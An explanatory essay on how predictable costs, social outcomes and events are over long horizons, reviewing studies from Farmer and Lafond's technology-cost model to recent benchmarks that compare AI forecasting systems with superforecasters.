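New technologies seem a poor subject for long-range forecasts, because nobody can predict an invention without more or less making it. Their costs are surprisingly regular all the same. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and milk, whose costs had fallen by a steady percentage each year on average. They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend:

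yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it continues. Apart from a correction for small samples, the expected squared error after τ years is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from the random walk described earlier, because the expected squared error from independent shocks grows in proportion to time. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. A forecaster who thinks costs are falling by 10% a year when the true rate is 8% adds the same error every year, so the total error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². The next table gives τ + τ²/m, the expected squared error as a multiple of the variance of one year's shock.

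| Yearly changes used to estimate the trend | 5 years ahead | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 16 | 45 |
| 33 | 5.8 | 13 | 32 |
| Trend known exactly | 5 | 10 | 20 |

When a forecaster estimates a trend from only five yearly changes, four fifths of the squared error at 20 years comes from misjudging the trend. The forecaster's error at 10 years is as large as the error someone who knew the true trend would make at 30. A longer record or a better theory could therefore extend such forecasts a lot without predicting any future shocks, but only as long as the trend itself doesn't change.

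#### How well the formula worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from points in the past, up to 20 years ahead, using only earlier data, usually just five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. The formula fit well once they assumed that each year's shock partly carries over into the next. However, they chose the strength of this carry-over to match the errors, and the individual cost series suggested a much weaker carry-over.

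The forecasts showed little sign of rare, enormous misses, so drift seems to matter more than shocks for these technologies. Beyond 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than predicted, but few data series were long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies favoured the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had shown no statistically clear decline, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose using the full record, so a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

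Knowing more about a technology may not improve forecasts much either. Wright's law, a common alternative, predicts cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. This suggests that the errors came mostly from the same surprises.

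#### The example of solar panels

In 2013, a forecaster could be almost certain that solar panels would be cheaper by 2030, but not by how much. Their price had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a decline of about 10% a year and a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. Their formula gives a median forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13, a factor of more than seven either way.

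A "no change" forecast would do much worse. Its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ², so in the simple model the trend forecast is more accurate at every lead time as long as μ is larger than K/√m. For solar panels, μ is about 10% and K/√m is 2.6%. The forecaster's advantage over "no change" therefore keeps growing with lead time and has no horizon until the trend breaks. The model doesn't predict when that will happen, and few of the cost series are long enough to test forecasts more than 20 years ahead.

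### What makes a quantity predictable for decades

Four features make forecasting easier. Inertia and physical constraints keep yearly changes small, feedback stops those changes from accumulating, and shocks are rarer when no one has the power to overturn the outcome.

A quantity has inertia if most of what will determine it in 20 years already exists. Populations have inertia because people live for a long time, but it weakens over longer periods. According to World Bank projections from 1998, about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, and they would make up only a third of the population. A 50-year population forecast is therefore mostly about people who haven't been born yet. The level of GDP has plenty of inertia, but GDP growth has almost none. A country that is rich today will very probably be fairly rich in 20 years, whatever its growth rate next year.

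**Physical constraints.** Anyone who is 60 in 2060 must have been born by 2000. Constraints like this let forecasters rule out most conceivable futures without knowing what people want. They may also help to explain why experts could foresee nuclear proliferation decades ahead, since a country must build facilities that take years to complete before it can test a bomb.

Feedback pulls some economic quantities back towards their average. Unusually high or low growth tends not to last, and a central bank that raises interest rates whenever inflation climbs brings inflation back down. This makes the historical average, or base rate, a good forecast for a long time and leaves a skilled forecaster little to add. That hardly matters to a planner, because a reliable base rate is as useful as a reliable expert. But the base rate stays reliable only while someone maintains the feedback. If a government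 stops trying to control inflation, the old average is no longer a good guide.

**Outcomes are easier to forecast when no small group can change them.** Birth rates depend on the decisions of billions of people, whose individual surprises mostly cancel out. Migration can change within months when one government opens a border or starts a war, and it made many population forecasts for the Middle East wrong. But surprises cancel out only if they are independent. Birth rates fell faster than expected in several countries at once, so all the UN's projections for 2000 were too high. If the errors for different countries have a correlation of 0.1, averaging over equally large countries cannot reduce the error below about a third of a single country's.

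A quantity doesn't need all four. Only a few people decide whether to build a bomb, but strong physical constraints make up for that. A secession can depend on one referendum or one leader's change of mind, with no physical constraint to slow it down. Experts had no advantage in forecasting secessions.

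## Separating forecasters' errors from chance in human affairs

Experts had no advantage in forecasting secessions, and we can't tell from their scores whether they missed signs or there were few to find. Meteorologists can run a model of the atmosphere many times, but nobody has such a model of politics, so researchers have used less direct methods. They have sorted forecasters' errors into types, given the same rich data to many teams, rerun small pieces of history, and measured how much more accurate sophisticated methods are than simple ones.

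Most of these studies report R², the share of squared error that a forecaster removes compared with predicting the average every time. For yes-or-no events, R² is how much the forecaster reduces the Brier score, as a share of the score from always forecasting the base rate. If someone achieves an R² of 0.2 on new cases, at least a fifth of the variation was predictable. The rest could be chance or predictable variation that the forecaster missed.

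### Noise, bias and information

In 2021, Satopää and colleagues proposed a model that splits differences in accuracy into bias, noise and information. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, as when someone says 30% on Monday and 45% on Thursday without having learned anything. Information is variation that tracks the outcomes.

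The model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity ends up above a threshold, and that each forecaster sees an imperfect signal of that quantity. If the quantity has a variance of 1, a forecaster's information is the covariance between the signal and the quantity, which runs from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one. The rest of the signal's variance is noise. Forecasters can't tell information from noise and treat the whole signal as information, so noise makes their probabilities too extreme.

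In this model, two forecasters can have the same score but very different room for improvement. In the table, the event happens half the time, no forecaster is biased, and the values for information and noise are invented.

| Forecaster | Information | Noise | Brier score | Brier score without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.237 | 0.185 |
| Less noisy | 0.40 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
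| Better informed | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.185 | 0.115 |

The less noisy forecaster knows no more than the ordinary one and can't improve further by becoming more consistent. The better-informed forecaster has shown that much more of the outcome was foreseeable, and could still improve a lot just through greater consistency.

Whether superforecasters' success suggests that much better forecasts are possible therefore depends on where their advantage comes from. If their forecasts are mostly less noisy and less biased, further gains of this kind are limited, because noise and bias can't fall below zero. An AI system that always gave the same answer to the same evidence would soon achieve the remaining gains. If superforecasters mostly extract more information, then ordinary forecasters were overlooking usable evidence, and there is no reason to think that superforecasters found all of it.

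Averaging many people's forecasts is a simple way to check for noise. As *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) points out, averaging reduces noise effectively but does not necessarily reduce bias or add information. The large gains from averaging in Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year forecasts are consistent with this.

The model does not measure how much information there is to find. A value of 1 means perfect foresight, and the gap between 0.75 and 1 might be due to evidence that someone could collect today or to events that nothing today determines. The split can also depend on how researchers run the test. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the model to versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained the most from information and little from reduced noise, while the version trained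 on the logarithmic score gained much more from reduced noise. Those two results held across evaluation methods, but the results for some other versions did not.

### One dataset and 160 teams

If forecasters fail because they lack data or use a poor method, many skilled teams with an excellent dataset should do much better. Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. The data came from a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, evictions and layoffs.

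The teams had 12,942 variables and could see the outcomes for 2,121 families. The organizers scored the final entries on another 1,591 families, whose outcomes they had kept hidden. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the winner's typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child. The other five outcomes were hard to predict too. The winning entries only modestly outperformed a regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

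Six outcomes are a small sample, but Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The few outcomes with a high R² mostly change slowly or grow in a regular way, such as whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

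Complicated models predicted little better than simple regressions. For the median outcome, they raised R² by 0.01 over a regression on the single most useful variable. For height, a regression on the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best complicated model.

In another 31% of comparisons, the one-variable regression beat the model that the researchers' procedure had selected, even though that regression was among the candidates. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best model with data from only about 2,000 families, which was all they had used by that point. A forecaster who had seen millions of families would not have had that problem. The median of 0.03 therefore makes these children's lives look more random than they were, though nobody can say by how much.

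### Interviews with the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, tried to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many because the child's grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's most accurate algorithm had predicted. To avoid leading questions, they kept the predicted and actual grades from the main interviewer in each case.

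The researchers divide prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the spread in grades among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is an algorithm's error in estimating the average grade for such a group. The table shows three of their cases, with invented names and grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data did not show |
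|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took his online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave her and her mother a lot of support |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the survey's lowest option was "not very close" |

All three count as irreducible error in this scheme because the scheme takes the survey as given. A stricter standard would count an error as irreducible only if no information obtainable at the time of the forecast could have prevented it. Only Charles's case clearly meets that standard, since nobody could have recorded when he was 9 which room he would study in six years later. A longer survey could have asked about Lola's relatives, and a finer scale could have captured more of Hennessey's trouble at home. A superhuman forecaster who had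 only the survey would still have missed both.

Asking more questions would not have been an easy fix. The interviews revealed no short list of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions, because different details mattered for different children. Every extra variable also makes the patterns harder to learn. A model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations has 500,500 effects to estimate, and the teams had data on 2,121 families. Someone who already understood how families work could rule out most of those effects in advance. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge and are unsure whether anyone ever will. An AI system that did acquire it could remove only the learning error.

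The interviews cannot show how large each part is. After the fact, it is easy to find a cause for almost any bad year at school, and many children with a similar story may have got the grades the algorithm predicted.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to politics. A war that depends on one leader's decision is more like Charles's grades than a whole cohort's average grade, in which individual surprises mostly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues found a small averaging effect within their survey. Outcomes that combined several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

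### Running history more than once

If identical starting points lead to different outcomes, nobody could have predicted which one would happen, however much they knew about the starting point. Unlike the other methods, reruns can therefore show an upper limit on accuracy.

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had separate groups of listeners choose from the same songs. Listeners could see how popular each song was within their own group, and the same song's popularity differed between groups. The quality of the songs cannot explain these differences, because every group had the same songs.

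A simple model shows how much early luck can matter. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of the downloads. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Before the first listener arrives, the best forecast of that share is 50%, which has an R² of 0. After n listeners, the best forecast is the song's current share, which has an R² of n/(n + 2). That is 80% after 8 listeners and 90% after 18, so an outcome that was entirely unpredictable at the start soon becomes highly predictable. If a political movement grows in the same way, a forecaster would gain more from noticing it early than from thinking harder about it before it began.

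But each group in such an experiment consists of different people, so someone who knew every listener's taste and order of arrival might have predicted each group's favourites. The experiment therefore shows the limit of prediction from the songs alone, and the limit for a forecaster with more information would be higher.

#### Predicting how far posts spread

Simulation offers another way to rerun events. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied how many times Twitter users would repost a link. They made each prediction before anyone had reposted the link, because early popularity reveals much of the final count. Their data covered 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

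Information about a post's content was nearly useless, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts the user had received in the past raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with complete data. Nothing else improved the predictions noticeably.

To find out how much better anyone could have done, Martin and colleagues simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network of 7 million users. They started each post 1,000 times from the same user and with the same contagiousness, meaning the average number of people to whom each sharer passes it on. The variation across those runs is pure chance within the simulation. The R² of a forecaster who knew everything about the starting point depended heavily on the assumptions:

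- If every post was equally contagious, the limit was about 0.93 at realistic levels of contagiousness.
- If contagiousness varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's exact value. The likely reason is that more contagious posts have larger and more variable outcomes.
- If every post had a contagiousness of 0.3 but the forecaster had only an estimate of it, R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate grew from 20% to 30%.

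Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far from the 0.48 they achieved. The evidence for this is weak, because a modest change in one assumption lowered the limit from 0.93 to 0.60, and they had no direct measurement of how contagious real posts are. They concede that their simulation greatly simplifies reality. They also infer from the success of a single variable, the user's past reposts, that most of the remaining variation is random. But they described the content crudely, sorting links into 100 topics by the words in their titles, and knowing an article's topic does little to show whether it is funny or infuriating. A forecaster who could read the articles and judge their appeal might well have done better.

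### Markets against simple models

Another approach is to see how much accuracy improves as methods become more sophisticated. If the best methods barely beat crude ones, perhaps little more accuracy can be gained. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

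Their baseline for football used only the average home advantage, and the simple model added each team's win rate over its last 16 games. For films, the baseline was the average opening-weekend revenue, and the simple model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before its release. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), in points for football and on a logarithmic scale for films. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

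| Forecast | Baseline error | Simple model's error | Market's error | R² of simple model | R² of market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final point difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Football, lopsided games only | 15.1 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Films, opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The markets' errors were about 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. In baseball, the two were equally accurate to two decimal places. A poll of football enthusiasts came within 1% of the market. To check whether the football market's forecasts left out obvious information, Goel and colleagues added the teams' identities, which did not make the forecasts more accurate. They conclude that information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

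#### Whether sport is a fair test

The writer Scott Alexander disagrees in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He argues that leagues design sport to be unpredictable, capping salaries and sharing out new talent to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a certain winner. Even a large improvement in forecasting skill will therefore look small in absolute terms. He points out that the market's 0.4-point gain over the simple model was half the 0.8-point gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

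Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9, which made up 37% of the data. The baseline did worse on these games, as expected, but the gap between the simple model and the Las Vegas market stayed small, at about 2%. The simple model's strong performance therefore did not depend on evenly matched games. Alexander is not convinced, and the check doesn't fully answer him. Even a lopsided game is played under rules that keep teams similar, so the result is weak evidence about subjects that nobody designed to be uncertain.

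Films are such a subject, and there the simple model removed 87% of the squared error. But its inputs included the number of screens showing each film, which depends partly on cinemas' own forecasts of attendance, and web searches in the final week before release, which measure demand almost directly. The market forecasts came from prices on the day before release. A year earlier, neither the screen counts nor the searches would have existed, and the comparison between a market and a simple model might have come out quite differently.

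Alexander also compares sport with Metaculus, where most questions in the comparison he uses are about geopolitics. Professional forecasters there beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by about 0.04. This shows that the limit for sport doesn't apply to geopolitics, though part of the 0.13 points may arise simply because the base rate wasn't 50%.

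Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, defends its broader message in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks that most things people care about predicting are chaotic and about as hard to predict as next month's weather. That may be true, but the study can't confirm it, because chaos would show up as errors that grow with lead time, and the study did not compare forecasts made at different lead times. Reeves allows that his view may not hold for an actual superintelligence. He and Alexander draw opposite conclusions about how far AI forecasters will improve.

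### What a plateau can show

When many methods reach about the same accuracy and then stop improving, the plateau is a limit of the methods and data that people tried. We therefore can't conclude from the Challenge, the Twitter predictions or the comparison of markets with simple models that nobody could predict better.

Suppose an outcome depends equally on three independent things. One is in everyone's files, one could be learned by asking the right people, and one will be decided by a future accident. Good methods that use only the files will approach an R² of 0.33 but not exceed it. As these methods improve, their results will converge, which will make 0.33 look more and more like the limit of prediction. Someone who also asked the right people could reach 0.67. Only the remaining third of the variance is irreducible, but comparing methods that use the same files can't show this.

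Missing observations held back weather forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere in the same way until forecasters made full use of satellite data. In a recent example from social science, *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) compared a small survey with a population register covering far more people. Cantrell and colleagues recount that the survey data gave better predictions of births and adoptions, largely because the survey had asked people about their plans to have children. Births remained hard to predict even with the survey data, but a researcher with only the register could have added millions of people and tried every available algorithm without discovering that asking about plans improved the predictions.

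Of the four approaches, only reruns can show that something is unpredictable, and so far researchers have done them only in small artificial settings. The others set a lower bound on what a better forecaster could achieve. They provide almost no evidence about how accuracy changes with lead time, because each study either used a single lead time or ignored lead time.

| Study | Lead time | Compared different lead times? |
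|---|---|---|
| Satopää and colleagues' model | That of the forecasts it is applied to | No, lead time is not part of the model |
| Fragile Families Challenge, Cantrell and colleagues | 6 years | No |
| Music Lab | From the first listener to the end of the experiment | No |
| Martin and colleagues | One to two months | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Days | No |

These results therefore don't belong on one accuracy curve. Forecasts for films had an R² of 0.88 a day ahead, and forecasts of children's grades had an R² of 0.19 six years ahead, but the two differ in almost every other way too.

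Researchers could use the family study to measure how accuracy changes with lead time. They could predict the same outcomes at age 15 from only the data collected up to age 1, then up to ages 3, 5 and 9, which would give lead times of 14, 12, 10 and 6 years for the same children. Some of the improvement at shorter lead times would come from better measurement, since the study did not survey the children themselves until they were 9. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall with lead time because small differences between people have longer to widen and more events can intervene. They call for research on how fast it falls.

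## What AI forecasters have achieved so far

Measuring how accuracy falls with lead time requires many forecasts from the same forecaster, and human forecasts are slow and expensive to collect. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can answer thousands of questions in a day. The best forecasting systems built on these models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. Researchers know much less about how accurate these systems are over longer periods.

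### How the systems work

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes two leading systems. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question along with web search and calculation tools, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline. A model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries, then the system collects recent articles and filters out irrelevant ones. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and chooses a probability. If the question comes from a prediction market and the result differs a lot from the market price, a model reconsiders the forecast. This step lowered Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

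Averaging AI forecasts removes noise, as it does with human forecasts, and searching adds information. AI systems can also read far more than a person can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from FutureSearch about the future of the common cold. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

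ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) explains its format in *The Copier Line*. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market questions"), and a program generates the other half from data such as economic statistics and share prices ("dataset questions"). The two halves count equally in the overall score.

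The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market had 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. For its leaderboard, the institute then adds the market's average error on all the benchmark's questions and converts the result to a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Because the market's average error changes as new questions resolve, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

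In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was 14 to 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. About six months earlier, Bastani and colleagues had extrapolated past progress and expected parity in November 2026.

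The human forecasts come from 39 people on a single date in 2024, and the institute cautions that comparing them with current AI forecasts takes a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It adds that the ranking may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The overlap doesn't establish parity, though, especially when one side has only 57 resolved market questions. The comparison will depend on the 2024 forecasts until results are available from a new superforecaster round, which the institute planned for autumn 2026.

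The claim also covers only short lead times. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest lead times. The name of Cassi's leading entry contains the date 10 May 2026. If the system made its first forecasts that day, the July report scored it only on events at most ten weeks ahead. The superforecasters' resolved questions could have had lead times of up to two years.

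### Copied prices and question choice

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench see each market question's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus calculated the index a forecaster would get by simply submitting that price. The table compares that index with other scores from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
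|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models got nearly all of their accuracy on these questions from the market price, and would have done better by copying it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Cassi scored higher than the market, so copying the price can't explain its score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

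It is less certain that Cassi's system beats the market. In a test of 527 entries, a few will look good by luck, and no entry beat the market after Dominus corrected for this. Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters can fairly be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it scored well, probably on many of the same questions, so the correction should still apply to it.

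The models' dependence on market prices matters more at long lead times, because few questions about 2050 have a market. ForecastBench's own models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so their score of 51.5 probably understates what a good system could do without a market price. No results show how well the leading systems would do without one.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports other objections from superforecasters who took part in a survey by the institute. Some said that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. One noted that with new AI entries every two weeks, an entry would eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI. But the institute agrees that dataset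 questions may favour language models, and for that reason considers market questions the better test in some ways. However, half of the market prices are within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already consider those questions nearly settled.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, AI systems and people answer the same fifty or so questions, such as who will win an upcoming election. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

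With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking. Partway through the summer Cup, Preseen's system had dropped to 40th place, and only two of the spring's ten best human entrants and two of its best AI entrants were in the top ten again. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Each Cup also lasts only one season, so its lead times are at most a few months.

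Profits on prediction markets are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, but we hear more about the traders who win than about those who lose. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI can also search hundreds of markets for mispriced contracts every week. Such profits may therefore come as much from speed as from forecasting skill.

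Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how quickly this success fades on other kinds. Planners would often need answers to conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

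### Accuracy as the outcome approaches

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast the same events several times before the outcomes are known. Its questions come from Kalshi, and 76% of the 1,367 events in the study were about sport. Every model received the same news articles and market prices, so differences between models don't come from better searching.

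Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them in the final hours, when traders react to breaking news faster than the models do. Overall, the best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error.

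The models' early lead is encouraging but is little evidence of long-range foresight. Prophet Arena's lead times range from hours to weeks for most events, and the models had the market price to start from. Prices may also be less accurate soon after a market opens, when few people have traded.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *WORLDREASONER* on questions that had already resolved, hiding every article published after a simulated forecast date. The models chose the right answer 62 to 65% of the time when this date was early in the forecast period and 77 to 80% of the time when it was one day before the outcome. With live web access, which included later reports, they were right 86 to 94% of the time.

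In the study's main comparison, the same three models got 53 to 67% right from memory alone. If the questions are comparable, articles from early in the period added little on average. But the study doesn't show how accuracy changes over days or months, because "early" means the first third of each question's forecast period, whatever its length. Like most such tests, it also lacks a base rate for each lead time, so nobody can tell how much of the early accuracy required insight.

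### When growth breaks

More capable models forecast better on most of these tests, so we might expect the next generation to forecast further ahead as well. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an important exception. To create questions whose answers no model could have seen in training, they had computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and stopped each game at a certain turn. Language models then read a report on the state of the game world and forecast each civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven lead times. Wars and conquests can interrupt growth in the game, as in real history.

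The models forecast each outcome as five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that the model gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by forecast accuracy and by general capability, which they measured with an index of scores on standard AI tests. The correlation between the two rankings was +0.67 at the shortest lead time, so more capable models tended to forecast better. At the longest lead time it was −0.42, so more capable models tended to forecast worse. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

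The reversal came from the high end of the forecasts. More capable models were better at detecting growth and extrapolated it further. Their 90th percentiles were much higher than those of weaker models, while their 10th percentiles were about as accurate. This helped while growth lasted, but when a war or a collapse ended it, their high percentiles were far above the outcome. The more capable models gave wider ranges, mostly because the top end was so high, whereas overconfident forecasters usually give narrower ones.

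#### Fast growth and steady growth

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure slows them. They gave the models the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse. When they repeated the test with numbers that grow by a steady amount and then suddenly drop, more capable models did better, as usual, so sudden drops alone don't cause the reversal.

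| Data | Lead time | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv worlds | Shortest | +0.67 |
| Freeciv worlds | Longest | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with a temporary drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| Steady growth with a permanent drop | Up to 210 days | +0.70 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
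| COVID-19 in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The paper is inconsistent about the result for the temporary drop. The main text gives +0.61, one appendix gives +0.52, and another reports it as null. More capable models do not do worse in any of these versions, so the contrast with exponential growth still holds.

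More importantly, Merrill and colleagues never tested fast growth that continues. A model that extends growth should do well there, so whether bold extrapolation improves forecasts overall depends on how often fast growth continues. They chose the data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because fast growth had ended in each case, so those results can't show how often extrapolation would fail in practice.

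#### Measles

The measles data are better evidence because Merrill and colleagues used every pre-vaccine season with adequate records, whether mild or severe, for a total of 1,339 state-season combinations. The models saw 12 weeks of rising case counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. More capable models had lost their advantage by about 8 weeks ahead, and by 12 weeks they were less accurate than less capable ones. This reversal did not occur for influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively.

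The measles result depends partly on three models from the company Mistral. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant.

The models usually predicted too few cases. At 16 weeks, the actual count was above their 90th percentile about 79% of the time, when it should have been only 10%. More capable models did better on this measure. Some models still had average errors hundreds of times larger than those of the best models, which suggests that a minority of enormous overestimates caused much of that error. A system that rejected impossible numbers, such as more cases than a state has people, might avoid the worst of these overestimates.

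#### Telling the models what the numbers are

A model given only numbers is at a disadvantage, because it may not know that a series describes an epidemic, which must eventually run out of people to infect. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with labels. Naming the country and the starting date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, telling the model that the numbers described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. Labels also helped with house prices but made no difference for hyperinflation.

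The models failed on hyperinflation even though they could usually identify it. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country's economy, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices. It still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

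The improvement for COVID-19 is harder to interpret. Recent models were trained on text about the pandemic, so naming the country and date may have let them reproduce the outcome from that text. The measles label gave no disease, place or year, so memorization is a less likely explanation for the measles improvement.

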